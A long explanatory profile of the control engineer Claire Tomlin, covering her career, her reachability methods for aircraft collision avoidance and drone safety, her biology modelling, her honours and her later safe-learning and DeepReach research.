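# Claire Tomlin: career, research and honours of a control engineer

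## How did Tomlin come to work on the safety of automated systems?

Claire Tomlin is a control engineer who works out when people can rely on an automated system, such as an aircraft on autopilot, a drone or a robot, to stay safe. She chairs the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS) at the University of California, Berkeley, where she is the James and Katherine Lau Professor, according to the profile *Claire Tomlin* from CITRIS, a technology research centre shared by several University of California campuses. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Claire J. Tomlin*, credits her with tools that compute every configuration an autonomous system can reach. She began that work during her doctorate in the 1990s, when she studied how to keep aircraft apart if pilots can choose their own routes.

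Tomlin was born in Southampton, England, in 1969 and earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Waterloo in Ontario in 1992, a master's at Imperial College London in 1993 and a doctorate at Berkeley in 1998 (MacArthur Foundation, *Claire Tomlin*, 2006). All three degrees were in electrical engineering, the doctorate jointly with computer science. She settled on control while at Waterloo. "I was looking for ways to use math to tackle practical problems," she told the Stanford news writer Dawn Levy (*'Out of the blue,' a MacArthur award for aeronautics scholar Claire Tomlin*, 2006). Control theory suited that aim because it is the mathematics of steering a system by measuring its behaviour and adjusting its inputs, and the same equations apply to a thermostat, a ship's rudder or an airliner.

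Tomlin also spent time at several other institutions during her graduate years. The American Automatic Control Council's *Claire Tomlin* lists a graduate fellowship in applied sciences at Harvard and a research visit to the University of British Columbia, both in 1994, then visits to NASA's Ames Research Center between 1994 and 1998 and to the Honeywell Technology Center in 1997. Fellowships helped pay for her studies. 30 Years Later, a Canadian project that marks the anniversary of the 1989 murders at Montreal's École Polytechnique, lists two from 1992, including one from Canada's research council, and the Amelia Earhart awards for aeronautics research that she held from 1996 to 1998.

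NASA influenced Tomlin's path through its funding as well as its laboratory. According to Levy, a larger NASA effort to modernise air traffic control began midway through her doctorate. "It's a wonderful control problem," Tomlin said, describing the bottlenecks, the bad weather and the push to automate some of controllers' manual work. NASA grants supported both papers in which she and her Berkeley colleagues proposed a solution: Pappas, Tomlin and colleagues (1997), *A Next Generation Architecture for Air Traffic Management Systems*, and Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry (1998), *Conflict resolution for air traffic management*. Part of the money for the 1997 paper came through Honeywell in the year she visited the company.

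The American system of the time sent aircraft along fixed airways between radio beacons, and controllers kept them apart by voice over crowded radio channels. The Federal Aviation Administration expected traffic to grow by 3 to 5 percent a year for at least the next 15 years, while most control centres ran on computers nearly 30 years old. The aviation community proposed "free flight", under which pilots would use satellite navigation to choose their own route, altitude and speed. This promised to save fuel and time. But although fixed airways waste airspace, they make traffic predictable, and controllers depend on that to spot and resolve conflicts. Pappas and colleagues proposed a compromise in which ground control would keep its authority around busy airports, and elsewhere aircraft would plan their own paths and resolve conflicts among themselves. A failed computer on one aircraft would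 then leave most of the system working, but someone still had to show that the aircraft's own software would keep them apart.

### States that are already unsafe

Control engineers describe a system by its *state*, the list of numbers needed to work out what it can do next. For a car approaching a wall, the state is its speed and its distance from the wall. A car that brakes at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s (72 km/h) therefore travels 400/10, or 40 metres.

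A car doing 20 m/s with a wall 39 metres ahead is already in an unsafe state, even though it has not hit anything yet, because it will hit the wall whatever the driver or the software does. At 10 m/s the same brakes need only 10 metres to stop the car, and at 30 m/s they need 90. The *unsafe set* contains every state from which the controller cannot guarantee avoiding a failure. On a graph of distance against speed, its edge is the curve *v*²/(2*a*), which also gives a rule for driving. A car with more room than the curve requires does not have to brake yet, a car exactly on the curve must brake as hard as it can, and a car with less room will crash whatever the controller does.

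The calculation is more complicated if the wall is replaced by a second car, also doing 20 m/s, whose driver might brake at up to 8 m/s². That car could stop in 25 metres and the follower needs 40, so the follower must keep a gap of at least 15 metres, or more if we allow for reaction time. The follower cannot know whether the driver in front will brake, so a guarantee has to cover the worst that driver can do. If it also had to cover the car in front stopping instantly, which is impossible, the gap would be 40 metres again. The size of the unsafe set therefore depends on the limits assumed for the other driver, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those assumptions.

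The general tool behind these examples is the *reachable set*, the set of states a system can get to from a given starting set. One can compute it forwards from the system's current state and check whether it includes anything dangerous, or start from the failure and work backwards to every state that could lead there. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial that Tomlin co-wrote, takes the second approach and defines the unsafe set as the states from which a disturbance can force the system into failure despite the best control. A disturbance here is any input the controller does not command, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's actions. The tutorial also explains that most checks by simulation fall short because each run follows only one course of events, while a proof of safety has to account for all of them.

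An aircraft adds a difficulty that the car did not have. Its position and speed change smoothly, but switching its autopilot between modes (hold this altitude, turn to that heading) abruptly changes the rules of motion. Engineers call a system that combines continuous motion with discrete jumps a *hybrid system*. The MacArthur Foundation's example is a power plant, with valves that are open or shut and water whose temperature and pressure vary continuously. Tomlin (2004) noted in *Hybrid Control*, the abstract of a talk at Stanford, that many engineered systems are hybrid on purpose, because separate modes keep a design simple and its operation flexible. But modes also bring dangers, and Pappas and colleagues mention several crashes that followed from "mode confusion", in which a pilot loses track of the aircraft's mode and responds wrongly.

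In the 1990s, control theorists had differential equations for smooth motion, and computer scientists had ways of checking that a program's jumps between states never led to a forbidden one. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, a later and more general account of the method by Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, describes hybrid systems as the field where the two disciplines had begun to meet. The three kept the full nonlinear equations of motion inside each mode, whereas much of the work in computer science had replaced them with simpler equations that a program could check automatically.

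### Two aircraft as a game

Tomlin's doctoral thesis, *Hybrid control of air traffic management systems*, dates from 1998. Her entry in Academic Tree, a database of supervisors and their students, lists S. Shankar Sastry as her adviser. In the conflict-resolution paper of the same year, Tomlin, Sastry and George Pappas, another member of the Berkeley group, considered two aircraft on converging paths and asked from which starting positions a manoeuvre is certain to keep them apart.

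The official separation between aircraft in American en-route airspace was defined by an imaginary cylinder around each one, 2.5 nautical miles in radius and, at most altitudes, 1,000 or 2,000 feet high. Two aircraft were in conflict when their cylinders overlapped, which at the same altitude meant they were less than five nautical miles apart. Aircraft already carried TCAS, a collision alarm that directed pilots to climb or descend, but Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry pointed out in *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management* that its advice had no formal proof behind it.

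Only relative motion matters to a collision, so the authors used a map centred on aircraft 1, with the *x* axis pointing along its heading. The state consists of the position (*x*, *y*) of aircraft 2 on this map and the angle *φ* between the two headings. When neither aircraft is turning, *x* changes at the rate −*v*₁ + *v*₂ cos *φ* and *y* at the rate *v*₂ sin *φ*, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two speeds. Failure means that aircraft 2 is in the disc *x*² + *y*² ≤ 5².

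Aircraft 1 can choose its own speed but not that of aircraft 2, which it may not know because the other crew's intentions may be uncertain or the data link may have failed. The paper therefore models the encounter as a *differential game*, a contest in continuous time between a controller and an opponent. Aircraft 1 tries to maximise the final distance between them, while aircraft 2 tries to minimise it. The unsafe set contains every position from which aircraft 2 can win. The model does not imply that the other pilot is trying to cause a collision. Bansal and colleagues explain that a disturbance might happen to be the worst possible one for whatever the controller has chosen, so a controller that can beat a deliberate opponent can also cope with an indifferent one.

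In the game where both aircraft fly straight and can change only their speed, aircraft 1 should fly at its lowest allowed speed if aircraft 2 is ahead of it, and at its highest if aircraft 2 is behind. In the worst case, aircraft 2 flies at its highest speed when it is approaching and at its lowest when it is moving away. For more complicated games, the edge of the unsafe set is found by solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

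Two aircraft cannot always stay five miles apart by changing speed alone, but turning early enough can keep them separated. In the paper's example, *v*₁ ranges from 2 to 4 and *v*₂ from 1 to 5, in units scaled to make the pictures readable. Aircraft 2 starts ten miles behind aircraft 1, on the same line and heading. Even if aircraft 1 flies at its top speed of 4, aircraft 2 may fly at 5 and close the gap to less than five miles. A longer head start only delays this. If both aircraft instead turn left by 45 degrees at the same moment, they remain ten miles apart, but aircraft 2 is now 7.1 miles to one side of aircraft 1's path (10 × sin 45°). No change of speed can bring them closer than that while they hold these headings. If they waited to turn until the gap was 7 miles, the sideways distance would be 4.95 miles, just short of the required five.

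The manoeuvre that Tomlin and her co-authors verified is a sequence of such turns:

1. Both aircraft cruise until they are a set distance apart.
2. Both change heading by a fixed angle and fly on until each is a set distance to the side of its old path.
3. Both return to their original heading and hold it until they are far enough apart again.
4. Both turn the opposite way and fly back to the old path.
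5. Both resume their cruise.

Each leg is a discrete mode, either cruise, left, straight or right. Within a mode, the relative position changes smoothly according to the equations above, and at each switch the whole map rotates by the angle of the turn. Pilots and controllers already used manoeuvres of this kind, and the authors gave that as a reason for choosing them, since crews understand them and autopilots can fly them. The mathematics was needed to work out how early to turn, which way, and how far to go.

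For the worked example, the authors had the two paths cross at right angles, allowed turns of 45 degrees to either side, and considered only traffic within 25 miles. They first computed the unsafe set for each mode as if the aircraft would stay in that mode permanently. A position that is unsafe in cruise may be safe in the left turn, in which case the aircraft can avoid a conflict by switching in time. Switching cannot help in positions that are unsafe in every mode, and these make up a much smaller region than the unsafe set for cruising alone. They then placed the switches on the edge of that smaller region and worked backwards through the modes again, looking for further positions from which the opponent could force a conflict. After three rounds the set stopped growing, so longer chains of switches could not add any unsafe positions.

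This proves that the two aircraft never come within five miles of each other if the encounter starts outside the final unsafe set, aircraft 1 follows the prescribed speeds and switches, and aircraft 2 turns on cue and keeps its speed within the stated range, however it varies. The scheme is also "least restrictive". Well away from the unsafe set, aircraft 1 may fly however it likes, to save fuel or keep passengers comfortable, and only at the edge must it take the one action that keeps it out. The car's braking rule works the same way, but its curve is easier to compute.

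That statement depends heavily on its conditions. Aircraft 2's speed is unpredictable, but it reliably turns at the same instant as aircraft 1, so this is a test of a cooperative manoeuvre under some uncertainty. Pappas and colleagues separately treated encounters without communication, in which an aircraft has to assume the worst about all of the other's actions. The model also keeps both aircraft at the same altitude, lets them change heading instantly and ignores lift and drag. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry describe a manoeuvre of this sort as "proven to be safe within the limits of the models used".

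The edge of the unsafe set was harder to compute when the pilots controlled their rate of turn instead of their speed. It has a kink wherever one of the aircraft should reverse its turn, and for certain ranges of turn rate the surfaces that form it intersect. There, Tomlin and her colleagues could not be sure that the action they had calculated was the only safe one. A general answer required solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation numerically, even where its solutions have kinks and breaks, and they listed this among the problems they were already working on. In September 1998 Tomlin joined the Stanford faculty as an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics.

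## What did she do at Stanford, and why did she win a MacArthur Fellowship?

Tomlin stayed at Stanford until 2007 and rose from assistant to associate to full professor, according to her IEEE Control Systems Society biography. She was still an associate professor in September 2006, so her last promotion came near the end of her time there. She also had a courtesy appointment in electrical engineering and ran the Hybrid Systems Laboratory. Levy noted in 2006 that she was the only woman on her department's faculty. By then she had written about 120 technical articles and was advising five doctoral students at Stanford and two at Berkeley, where she had also held a post since 2005.

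When she arrived at Stanford, Tomlin still needed a reliable way to compute the unsafe set for aircraft that steer by turning. She worked on this with Ian Mitchell and Alexandre Bayen, who earned Stanford doctorates in 2002 and 2004. An early version of their equation was poorly suited to computers. A second version ran well but could give wrong answers for some awkwardly shaped sets. The third came with a proof, published in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005).

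### Growing the collision zone backwards

The paper's main example uses the same map as Tomlin's 1998 work, centred on aircraft 1, and the same three variables, *x*, *y* and *φ*. Each aircraft now flies at a fixed speed, *v*₁ or *v*₂, and steers by turning. Aircraft 1 is the evader and turns at a rate *ω*₁. Aircraft 2 is the pursuer and turns at a rate *ω*₂. Both rates have a maximum. The state changes as follows:

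d*x*/d*t* = −*v*₁ + *v*₂ cos *φ* + *ω*₁*y*

d*y*/d*t* = *v*₂ sin *φ* − *ω*₁*x*

d*φ*/d*t* = *ω*₂ − *ω*₁

If neither aircraft turns, these equations reduce to those in the 1998 paper. The extra terms appear because the map rotates with aircraft 1, so when aircraft 1 turns left, everything around it on the map swings to the right.

The authors then need a way to store the shape of the collision zone in a computer. They use a function that is negative inside the zone, zero on its edge and positive outside. If the aircraft must stay a distance *R* apart, a suitable function is

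*g* = √(*x*² + *y*²) − *R*

With *R* set at the five nautical miles that American rules require, *g* is 2 when the aircraft are seven miles apart and −2 when they are three miles apart. One can picture *g* as the height of a landscape, with the edge of the zone as its coastline. The computer moves the coastline by raising or lowering the land. Corners in the coastline cause little trouble because the land has no sudden cliffs.

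The calculation starts with this landscape at time zero and runs backwards. If *V* is the height at an earlier time *t*, with *V* = *g* at time zero, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation is

∂*V*/∂*t* + min(0, *H*) = 0

where

*H* = max over *ω*₁, min over *ω*₂, of (*p* d*x*/d*t* + *q* d*y*/d*t* + *r* d*φ*/d*t*)

and *p*, *q* and *r* are the slopes of *V* in the *x*, *y* and *φ* directions. The expression in brackets is the rate at which *V* changes as the aircraft move. Aircraft 1 chooses its turn to make that rate as high as possible, and aircraft 2 chooses its own to make it as low as possible. Where the result is negative, the pursuer is winning ground, and the computer lowers the land there with each step back in time. Everywhere else it leaves the land alone. The zone can therefore grow but never shrink, and the states below sea level at the end make up the unsafe set.

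Suppose two airliners approach head-on at 480 knots each, or eight miles a minute, and neither can turn. The gap closes at 16 miles a minute, so *H* is −16, and one minute back in time the edge of the unsafe set has moved from five miles ahead of aircraft 1 to 21 miles. If aircraft 2 is directly behind at the same speed and heading, the gap stays constant, *H* is zero and the edge does not move. So the unsafe set stretches many miles in front of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it. Once the aircraft can turn, the set also stops growing in front, because aircraft 1 can get out of the way if it has enough warning. The authors ran their calculation back until the set no longer changed.

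Without the "min(0, *H*)", the equation would only test whether the aircraft are too close at the final moment, so aircraft 1 could fly straight through the forbidden zone, leave it before the clock stopped and count as safe. The proof handles this by letting the pursuer freeze the game at any moment, including the moment of collision, and then showing that the frozen game has exactly the same unsafe set as the real one.

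They also gave the pursuer a small advantage in information. Aircraft 2 can respond to the turn that aircraft 1 is making at that instant, though it cannot see future turns. Real autopilots respond only to the current state, so this assumption can make the unsafe set too large but never too small. The result is somewhat pessimistic, particularly when the "pursuer" represents something that barely changes, such as an aircraft's uncertain weight, because the equation allows that weight to vary from moment to moment in whatever way does most harm.

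The same solution also gives the evasive action. In the expression for *H*, the evader's turn rate *ω*₁ multiplies the quantity *py* − *qx* − *r*. If that quantity is positive, aircraft 1 should turn as hard as it can to the left, and if it is negative, to the right. The onboard computer only has to look up the slopes of *V* at the current state. Older methods computed the shortest time in which the pursuer could force a collision, which gave no guidance outside the unsafe set, where an aircraft can still avoid one. The 2005 method gives slopes on both sides of that set's edge, although the paper lists turning them into provably safe control laws as work in progress.

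### How accurate was it?

Mitchell and colleagues chose this example because they could check the answer. The mathematician A. W. Merz had solved it in 1972 as "the game of two identical cars", with the pursuer at the centre of the map. Mitchell reworked the solution with the evader at the centre, and the group compared about 240,000 points on the exact edge with the computer's version. On a grid with 126 points along each axis, or about two million in all, they found an average error below 3 percent of the spacing between neighbouring grid points and a largest error of about one full spacing.

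However, those errors can make the computed unsafe set either too large or too small. The theorem guarantees that the exact solution of the equation is the exact unsafe set, but the program only approximates that solution, and it may label a thin strip of unsafe states as safe. An engineer who wanted a strict guarantee would have to add a margin. The grid also restricts the method to small problems, because its size grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, a problem engineers call the *curse of dimensionality*. In 2005 the method was fast enough to explore systems with up to three variables interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible.

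The method needs only three variables for two airliners at cruising height. The group tried it on recorded traffic from the Oakland control centre, which covers northern California and Nevada. They treated each pair of aircraft as two games, with a different aircraft as the pursuer in each, and flagged a conflict whenever one entered the other's unsafe set. In one case, the program flagged a flight from Philadelphia approaching San Francisco and another crossing its path from Anchorage to Los Angeles. The recording showed that the controller had resolved the conflict by ordering the first aircraft down to 24,000 feet. Across about 1,600 such examples, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

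This is good evidence that the program can detect dangerous situations in ordinary traffic. The recordings do not test the escape manoeuvres, because the aircraft in them were following their controllers' instructions. Tomlin's group needed aircraft that would fly towards each other to test the manoeuvres.

### An F-15 in the path of a T-33

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, helped pay for the 2005 paper through a programme called Software Enabled Control, which ended with flights on full-sized jets. According to a National Academy of Engineering profile of Tomlin, the pilot of an F-15 fighter flew "blunders" into the path of a T-33, an old jet trainer, and the T-33 used her algorithm to avoid a collision. The profile gives no date, but *Automated multiple UAV flight* (Teo, Jang and Tomlin, 2004) places the flights in June 2004. According to a Boeing press release (2004), they took place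 at NASA's Dryden centre on Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the T-33 carried equipment that let it operate as a drone.

The Stanford team had rehearsed with two drones of its own, called DragonFly, each with a ten-foot wingspan. From June 2003 the drones flew side by side as if approaching parallel runways. One would swerve into the path of the other, which would compute the danger zone and make an emergency escape. The success of those flights led to the tests on the Boeing jets a year later.

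The problem is serious on parallel runways because there is so little room. Teo and Tomlin's *Computing Provably Safe Aircraft to Aircraft Spacing for Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* considers runways as little as 750 feet apart and counts anything within 500 feet as a loss of separation. Two aircraft flying side by side then have only 250 feet to spare, so one must fly behind the other, and the problem is to work out how far.

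In their method, unlike the 2005 game, the aircraft in danger commits to a single escape instead of choosing its best response from moment to moment. The escape might be a climbing turn that starts after 2.6 seconds and continues at 4.2 degrees a second until the heading has changed by 45 degrees, which takes about 13 seconds in all. Teo and Tomlin assume that the blundering aircraft makes the most dangerous moves it can, at any speed between 130 and 170 knots and with turns of up to 4.2 degrees a second either way. Its most dangerous move is sometimes to swerve away and then turn back. Because one aircraft's moves are fixed, they could solve the problem with formulas instead of a grid, and the formulas are quick enough for an onboard computer to use during the approach.

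They found that a gap of about 1,500 feet along the flight path was enough for two light aircraft approaching runways 750 feet apart at about 100 knots, with two seconds allowed for the pilot to react. The guarantee covers only the escape itself, because they assumed that an aircraft that finished its turn safely would remain safe afterwards, and they left the turbulence behind the other aircraft to a separate analysis.

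The June 2004 flights showed that software of this kind could run on a real jet and steer it clear of a human pilot who cut across its path. A handful of encounters cannot confirm a guarantee meant to cover every encounter, so the guarantee still rests on the mathematics. The tests also involved only two aircraft. They probably did not test the full game of the 2005 paper, in which both sides choose their turns freely, because the T-33 appears to have flown a prepared escape of the kind Teo and Tomlin describe.

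This was a military programme, although the academy's profile lists the jets among "large commercial platforms". According to Boeing, DARPA was already passing the technology to its project for unmanned combat aircraft. Stanford was one of eight outside teams, and the flights served several purposes. MIT News describes another team's experiment, in which the fighter's crew could treat the drone as a wingman.

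### Quadrotors and fruit flies

Tomlin's group also built the Stanford Testbed of Autonomous Rotorcraft for Multi-Agent Control (STARMAC), a fleet of small quadrotors, or helicopters with four rotors. They were cheap enough to risk crashing and small enough to fly on campus, which suited them to research on several vehicles working together. In 2006 Levy listed Tomlin's interests in this area as flying in formation, sharing control among the vehicles and keeping that control reliable over a radio link.

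Her other new subject was biology. Control engineers have long studied feedback in machines, and cells also regulate themselves through feedback, since genes produce proteins that switch other genes on and off. She and colleagues including the Stanford pathologist Jeffrey Axelrod published a model of the fruit fly's wing in *Science* in 2005. Each cell of the wing grows a tiny hair, and all the hairs point the same way. Biologists call this alignment *planar cell polarity*, and they wanted to know how it arises across thousands of cells.

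The model tracks proteins as they spread and react within and between neighbouring cells. A weak signal across the whole wing gives every cell a slight bias, which feedback between neighbours then amplifies. Tomlin tested the model against Axelrod's laboratory data, and the simulated protein concentrations were about the same as the measured ones. "That meant the model was plausible," she told Levy. She was right to claim only plausibility, because a different mechanism might produce the same concentrations.

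Other researchers later examined how much the result depended on the weak signal. In *Is a Persistent Global Bias Necessary for the Establishment of Planar Cell Polarity?*, Fischer, Houston and colleagues (2013) analysed the *Science* model alongside a rival from 2006 and found that both reproduced the hair patterns of normal and mutant wings, provided that the signal lasted throughout the wing's development. *Start small*, a more recent paper on the same puzzle, cites that finding and adds that polarity in both models is sensitive to noise without a lasting signal. The *Science* model therefore gave a workable account of how cells amplify a signal, but it had to assume that the signal was present.

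### From early awards to the MacArthur

Tomlin began winning awards as soon as she finished her doctorate. In 1998 she won Berkeley's Bernard Friedman prize in applied mathematics and a Terman Fellowship at Stanford. In 1999 she received a National Science Foundation CAREER award, which supports promising young faculty, and in 2001 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics honoured her teaching, according to the American Automatic Control Council. The council gave her its Donald P. Eckman Award, for young control engineers, in 2003.

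That year the magazine MIT Technology Review also named her to the TR100, its list of 100 young innovators. It credited her with prototype software that let aircraft detect one another, fly closer together and steer around bad weather, and suggested that this "could eliminate airport congestion", a large claim for a prototype. Richard Murray, an engineer at Caltech, was more cautious. He considered her methods essential for people who need to check that a system behaves as intended.

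Tomlin won a MacArthur Fellowship in September 2006, when she was 37. It paid $500,000 over five years, to spend as she liked. The MacArthur Foundation said it chose her mainly because she had developed practical algorithms for detecting when a hybrid system might become unsafe, and had shown how to design controllers guaranteed to keep it within safe limits. The foundation thought the results could apply beyond aviation, to power grids, military operations and business strategy. It also mentioned her newer work on teams of vehicles and on biological tissue.

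Tomlin learned of the award when Daniel Socolow, who directed the programme, telephoned and asked whether she knew any MacArthur Fellows. She named Daphne Koller, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Naomi Leonard, an engineer at Princeton. He replied, "Well, now there's a MacArthur Fellow you know even better." Tomlin told Levy she was so surprised that she couldn't talk.

She planned to spend some of the money learning biology. She was working with biologists more and more, but felt she lacked the background. "I know the systems I've worked on, but I'm building on sand," she said. With a sabbatical coming up, she hoped to take classes and do her own experiments.

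### When would airliners use it?

In its 2003 entry, MIT Technology Review forecast that her software would not be ready for civilian aircraft for at least ten years. Tomlin told the Los Angeles Times, in *Mathematician Is Chosen for ‘Genius’ Grant* (2006), that it would take "at least 10 to 15 years" to validate the systems well enough for commercial use, which pushed the earliest date back from 2013 to 2016. She was working with NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration on software that would first warn of collisions and suggest how to avoid them, and would eventually carry out the manoeuvre itself.

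Both forecasts set only a minimum, and both have held so far. In 2021 the Vanderbilt School of Engineering's *MacArthur Fellow, Berkeley engineer to deliver March 17 Hall Lecture* still described her work as "being considered" for the next American air traffic system and for managing drone traffic. The clearest civilian application of her work has been on the road, where engineers used her method to calculate how closely Scania trucks could follow one another at high speed to save fuel. They found that the usual gap could be much smaller if the driving were automated.

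Airliners did get a new collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, but it grew out of research at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In a survey of the field, Katz and colleagues (2025) list it among the systems that regulators have accepted, along with its predecessor, TCAS, the alarm already in use when Tomlin was a student. The Lincoln engineers used *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action in each state. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation applies the same principle to continuous time. The main difference is that the Lincoln engineers weighted the other aircraft's possible movements by probability, whereas Tomlin's method prepares for the worst one.

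Certification also concerned the Lincoln group. In a report on the new approach, Kochenderfer (2010) expected little difficulty with certification if engineers used the computer's output only as an aid when writing collision-avoidance rules by hand. If the output went directly into the aircraft, he thought the approval process might have to change and would still require rigorous simulation and flight tests.

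## How did her research at Berkeley turn to machine learning?

Tomlin joined the Berkeley faculty in 2005 and remained on Stanford's until 2007. In 2006 the MacArthur Foundation listed her as an associate professor at both. Her quadrotor testbed, STARMAC, kept its acronym when its name changed from the Stanford Testbed to the Stanford-Berkeley Testbed. Her group later used it to test whether a machine could teach itself to fly without crashing.

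CITRIS describes her current field as *safe learning*, which means letting a system improve from data while a separate calculation keeps it out of the unsafe set. A controller that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and some of those will cause a crash. Crashing does no damage in a simulator, but it may destroy a real helicopter. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) list the precautions earlier researchers took in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. One team kept a trained pilot ready to take over from a learning helicopter, another taught a car to do power slides on an empty test track, and a third flew an acrobatic quadrotor inside a net. These precautions would not help much with a drone working over a street.

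Tomlin's earlier method suited the problem well because it lets a program that is still learning to fly experiment, even clumsily, when it is away from the edge of the unsafe set.

### Two models of one machine

An early step came in 2011 from Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, a paper that Tomlin co-wrote. In *model predictive control*, the controller plans its inputs several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from wherever it has ended up. The plan depends on a model of how the machine moves, which the authors write as

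*x*ₙ₊₁ = *Ax*ₙ + *Bu*ₙ + *e*ₙ

Here *x*ₙ is the state at step *n* and *u*ₙ is the control input. The matrices *A* and *B* form the engineer's simple model of the machine, and *e*ₙ is the model's error, which is not known exactly but is assumed to stay within known limits.

The controller also keeps a second model, in which a statistical estimate replaces *e*ₙ and improves as data come in. For every candidate plan, it uses this learned model to predict performance and the simple model, with the worst allowed error at each step, to check safety. It rejects any plan that fails the safety test, however good the predicted performance, so bad data can make the machine fly badly but not break its limits.

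Suppose modelling error can push a drone up to 10 centimetres off course at each step, and feedback halves any existing error. The drone can be 10 centimetres off after one step, 15 after two and 17.5 after three, but never more than 20. A plan that stays 20 centimetres above the ground is then safe at every step. The plan must also end in a state from which a simple backup controller could keep the drone safe indefinitely.

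The group tried this on a quadrotor, which learned well enough to catch ping-pong balls thrown by a person. When they sabotaged the learning, the quadrotor still did not hit the ground. In a single room on the Berkeley campus, a controller of the same type used thermostat readings to work out how much heat came from people, equipment and sunshine. It cut energy use by up to 30 percent on warm days and up to 70 percent on cooler ones. In a seven-storey building, a variant saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day.

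However, the limits on *e*ₙ stay the same no matter how much the machine learns. Fisac and colleagues, again including Tomlin, later criticised the 2011 method for this. Limits that are too wide leave the machine little room to explore, but with limits that are too narrow, the real machine may leave the region calculated to be safe.

### Learning inside the safe region

The framework that Fisac's group proposed, which a journal published in 2019, uses data to correct the safety calculation as well as the flying. It starts from the Hamilton-Jacobi method of Tomlin's Stanford years. For each state *x*, the computer finds *V*(*x*), the smallest clearance the machine will ever have if its controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. The rule for choosing an action is then short:

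- If *V*(*x*) is above zero, carry out whatever the learning program wants.
- Otherwise, carry out the safest action, which is the one that raises *V* fastest against the worst disturbance.

The learning program can be of any type, because the rule does not depend on how it works.

The "disturbance" is everything the model leaves out, such as air swirling near the floor. Suppose a drone at full thrust can slow its fall at 6 m/s², but the unknown forces might take away 1.5 m/s² of that. A drone falling at 3 m/s then needs 3²/(2 × 4.5), or 1 metre, to stop, by the same formula as for a braking car. If measurements show that the unknown forces never take away more than 0.5 m/s², it needs only 82 centimetres, and the learning program can use another 18 centimetres of airspace.

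To get those measurements, the computer subtracts the model's predicted acceleration from the actual one. It then fits the differences with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates an unknown curve from scattered data and gives a margin of error at every point. The margin widens with distance from the data. In the experiments, the safety calculation assumed that the disturbance in each state lay within the estimate's 95 percent range.

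This range can be wrong, particularly early on, and recalculating the safe region takes seconds or longer. So the computer also uses each new measurement to estimate the probability that the true disturbance still lies within the current range. When that probability falls below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the drone is well inside the calculated safe region.

The paper also proves that the range does not have to be right everywhere. If we picture *V* as height again, with the edge of the safe region at sea level, the range only has to hold along one complete contour line between the drone and the sea. The safety controller can then always stop the drone from crossing that line. But finding the probability that the range holds along a whole contour takes a great deal of computation, and the available methods could handle only about 25 points at once. The flights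 therefore used a quicker check at the drone's current position, which shows only that the safe action will probably not make the drone less safe at that moment.

### Three flights

In the first experiment, a quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and at 10 centimetres, starting in mid-air with a learning controller whose settings were all zero. It immediately went into free fall. At the edge of the safe region, the safety controller applied full thrust, and the quadrotor stopped just above the floor. The two controllers kept taking over from each other for some time. After about 40 seconds the learned controller could climb, and after a minute it was roughly following the target heights. The quadrotor never crashed, but the interruptions slowed the learning, because the program learns little about its own commands while another controller is overriding them.

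The next flight tested the updating. The quadrotor began with a cautious limit of 1.5 m/s² on the disturbance, collected ten seconds of data and calculated a new safe region, which was too large. As the quadrotor flew lower, the measured disturbance kept approaching the edge of the predicted range, so the safety controller repeatedly held the vehicle away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the computer calculated a region between the first two in size, and the quadrotor resumed following its target.

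In the last experiment, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor that blew at a lighter quadrotor. With the probability check running, the quadrotor detected that the air near the floor no longer matched its model and avoided that area for the rest of the flight. Without the check, it hit the ground repeatedly.

The comparison with the fan is good evidence that the check matters, because the safety controller failed without it, but the test was small. The quadrotor was learning only to move up and down, cameras around the room measured its position, and the learning software ran on a laptop. The safety calculation had only two variables, height and vertical speed.

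### From two variables to ten

Larger problems run into the curse of dimensionality, which Tomlin's group had already met at Stanford. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid for height and vertical speed needs 10,000 points, a three-variable grid needs a million, and a six-variable grid needs a trillion. At eight bytes per point, the six-variable grid fills eight terabytes, and a nine-variable grid would fill eight million terabytes. In *DeepReach* (2020), presented at a conference the following year, Bansal and Tomlin wrote that standard grid methods were still limited to about five variables.

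DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network. The network takes in a state and a time and gives out a value for *V*, so the computer stores the network's settings instead of a number for every point. Normally one trains a network on examples with known answers, but here the answers are what the engineers are trying to find. Bansal and Tomlin used the equation itself as the teacher. In a form closely related to the 2005 version, it is

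min(∂*V*/∂*t* + *H*, *g* − *V*) = 0

where *g* is again the distance from the collision zone and *H* is the rate at which *V* changes when both sides play their best. The computer picks states at random, puts the network's *V* into the left-hand side and measures how far the result is from zero. It then adjusts the network to reduce that error. At the final moment *V* must equal *g*, which is known, so training starts there and gradually works backwards in time.

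The equation contains the slopes of *V*, so the network has to get those right as well. Most networks of the time built their output from straight segments, which represent slopes poorly. Bansal and Tomlin used sine waves instead. On a problem with a known answer, errors were about ten times larger in networks built from three other functions that were more common.

They tested DeepReach on four problems:

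| Variables | Problem | Grid points at 100 per variable | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two vehicles, described by their relative position | 1 million | 16 hours |
| 6 | The same two vehicles, described separately | 1 trillion | 17 hours |
| 9 | Three vehicles | 10¹⁸ | 20 hours |
| 10 | Two cars passing a stranded one | 10²⁰ | 25 hours |

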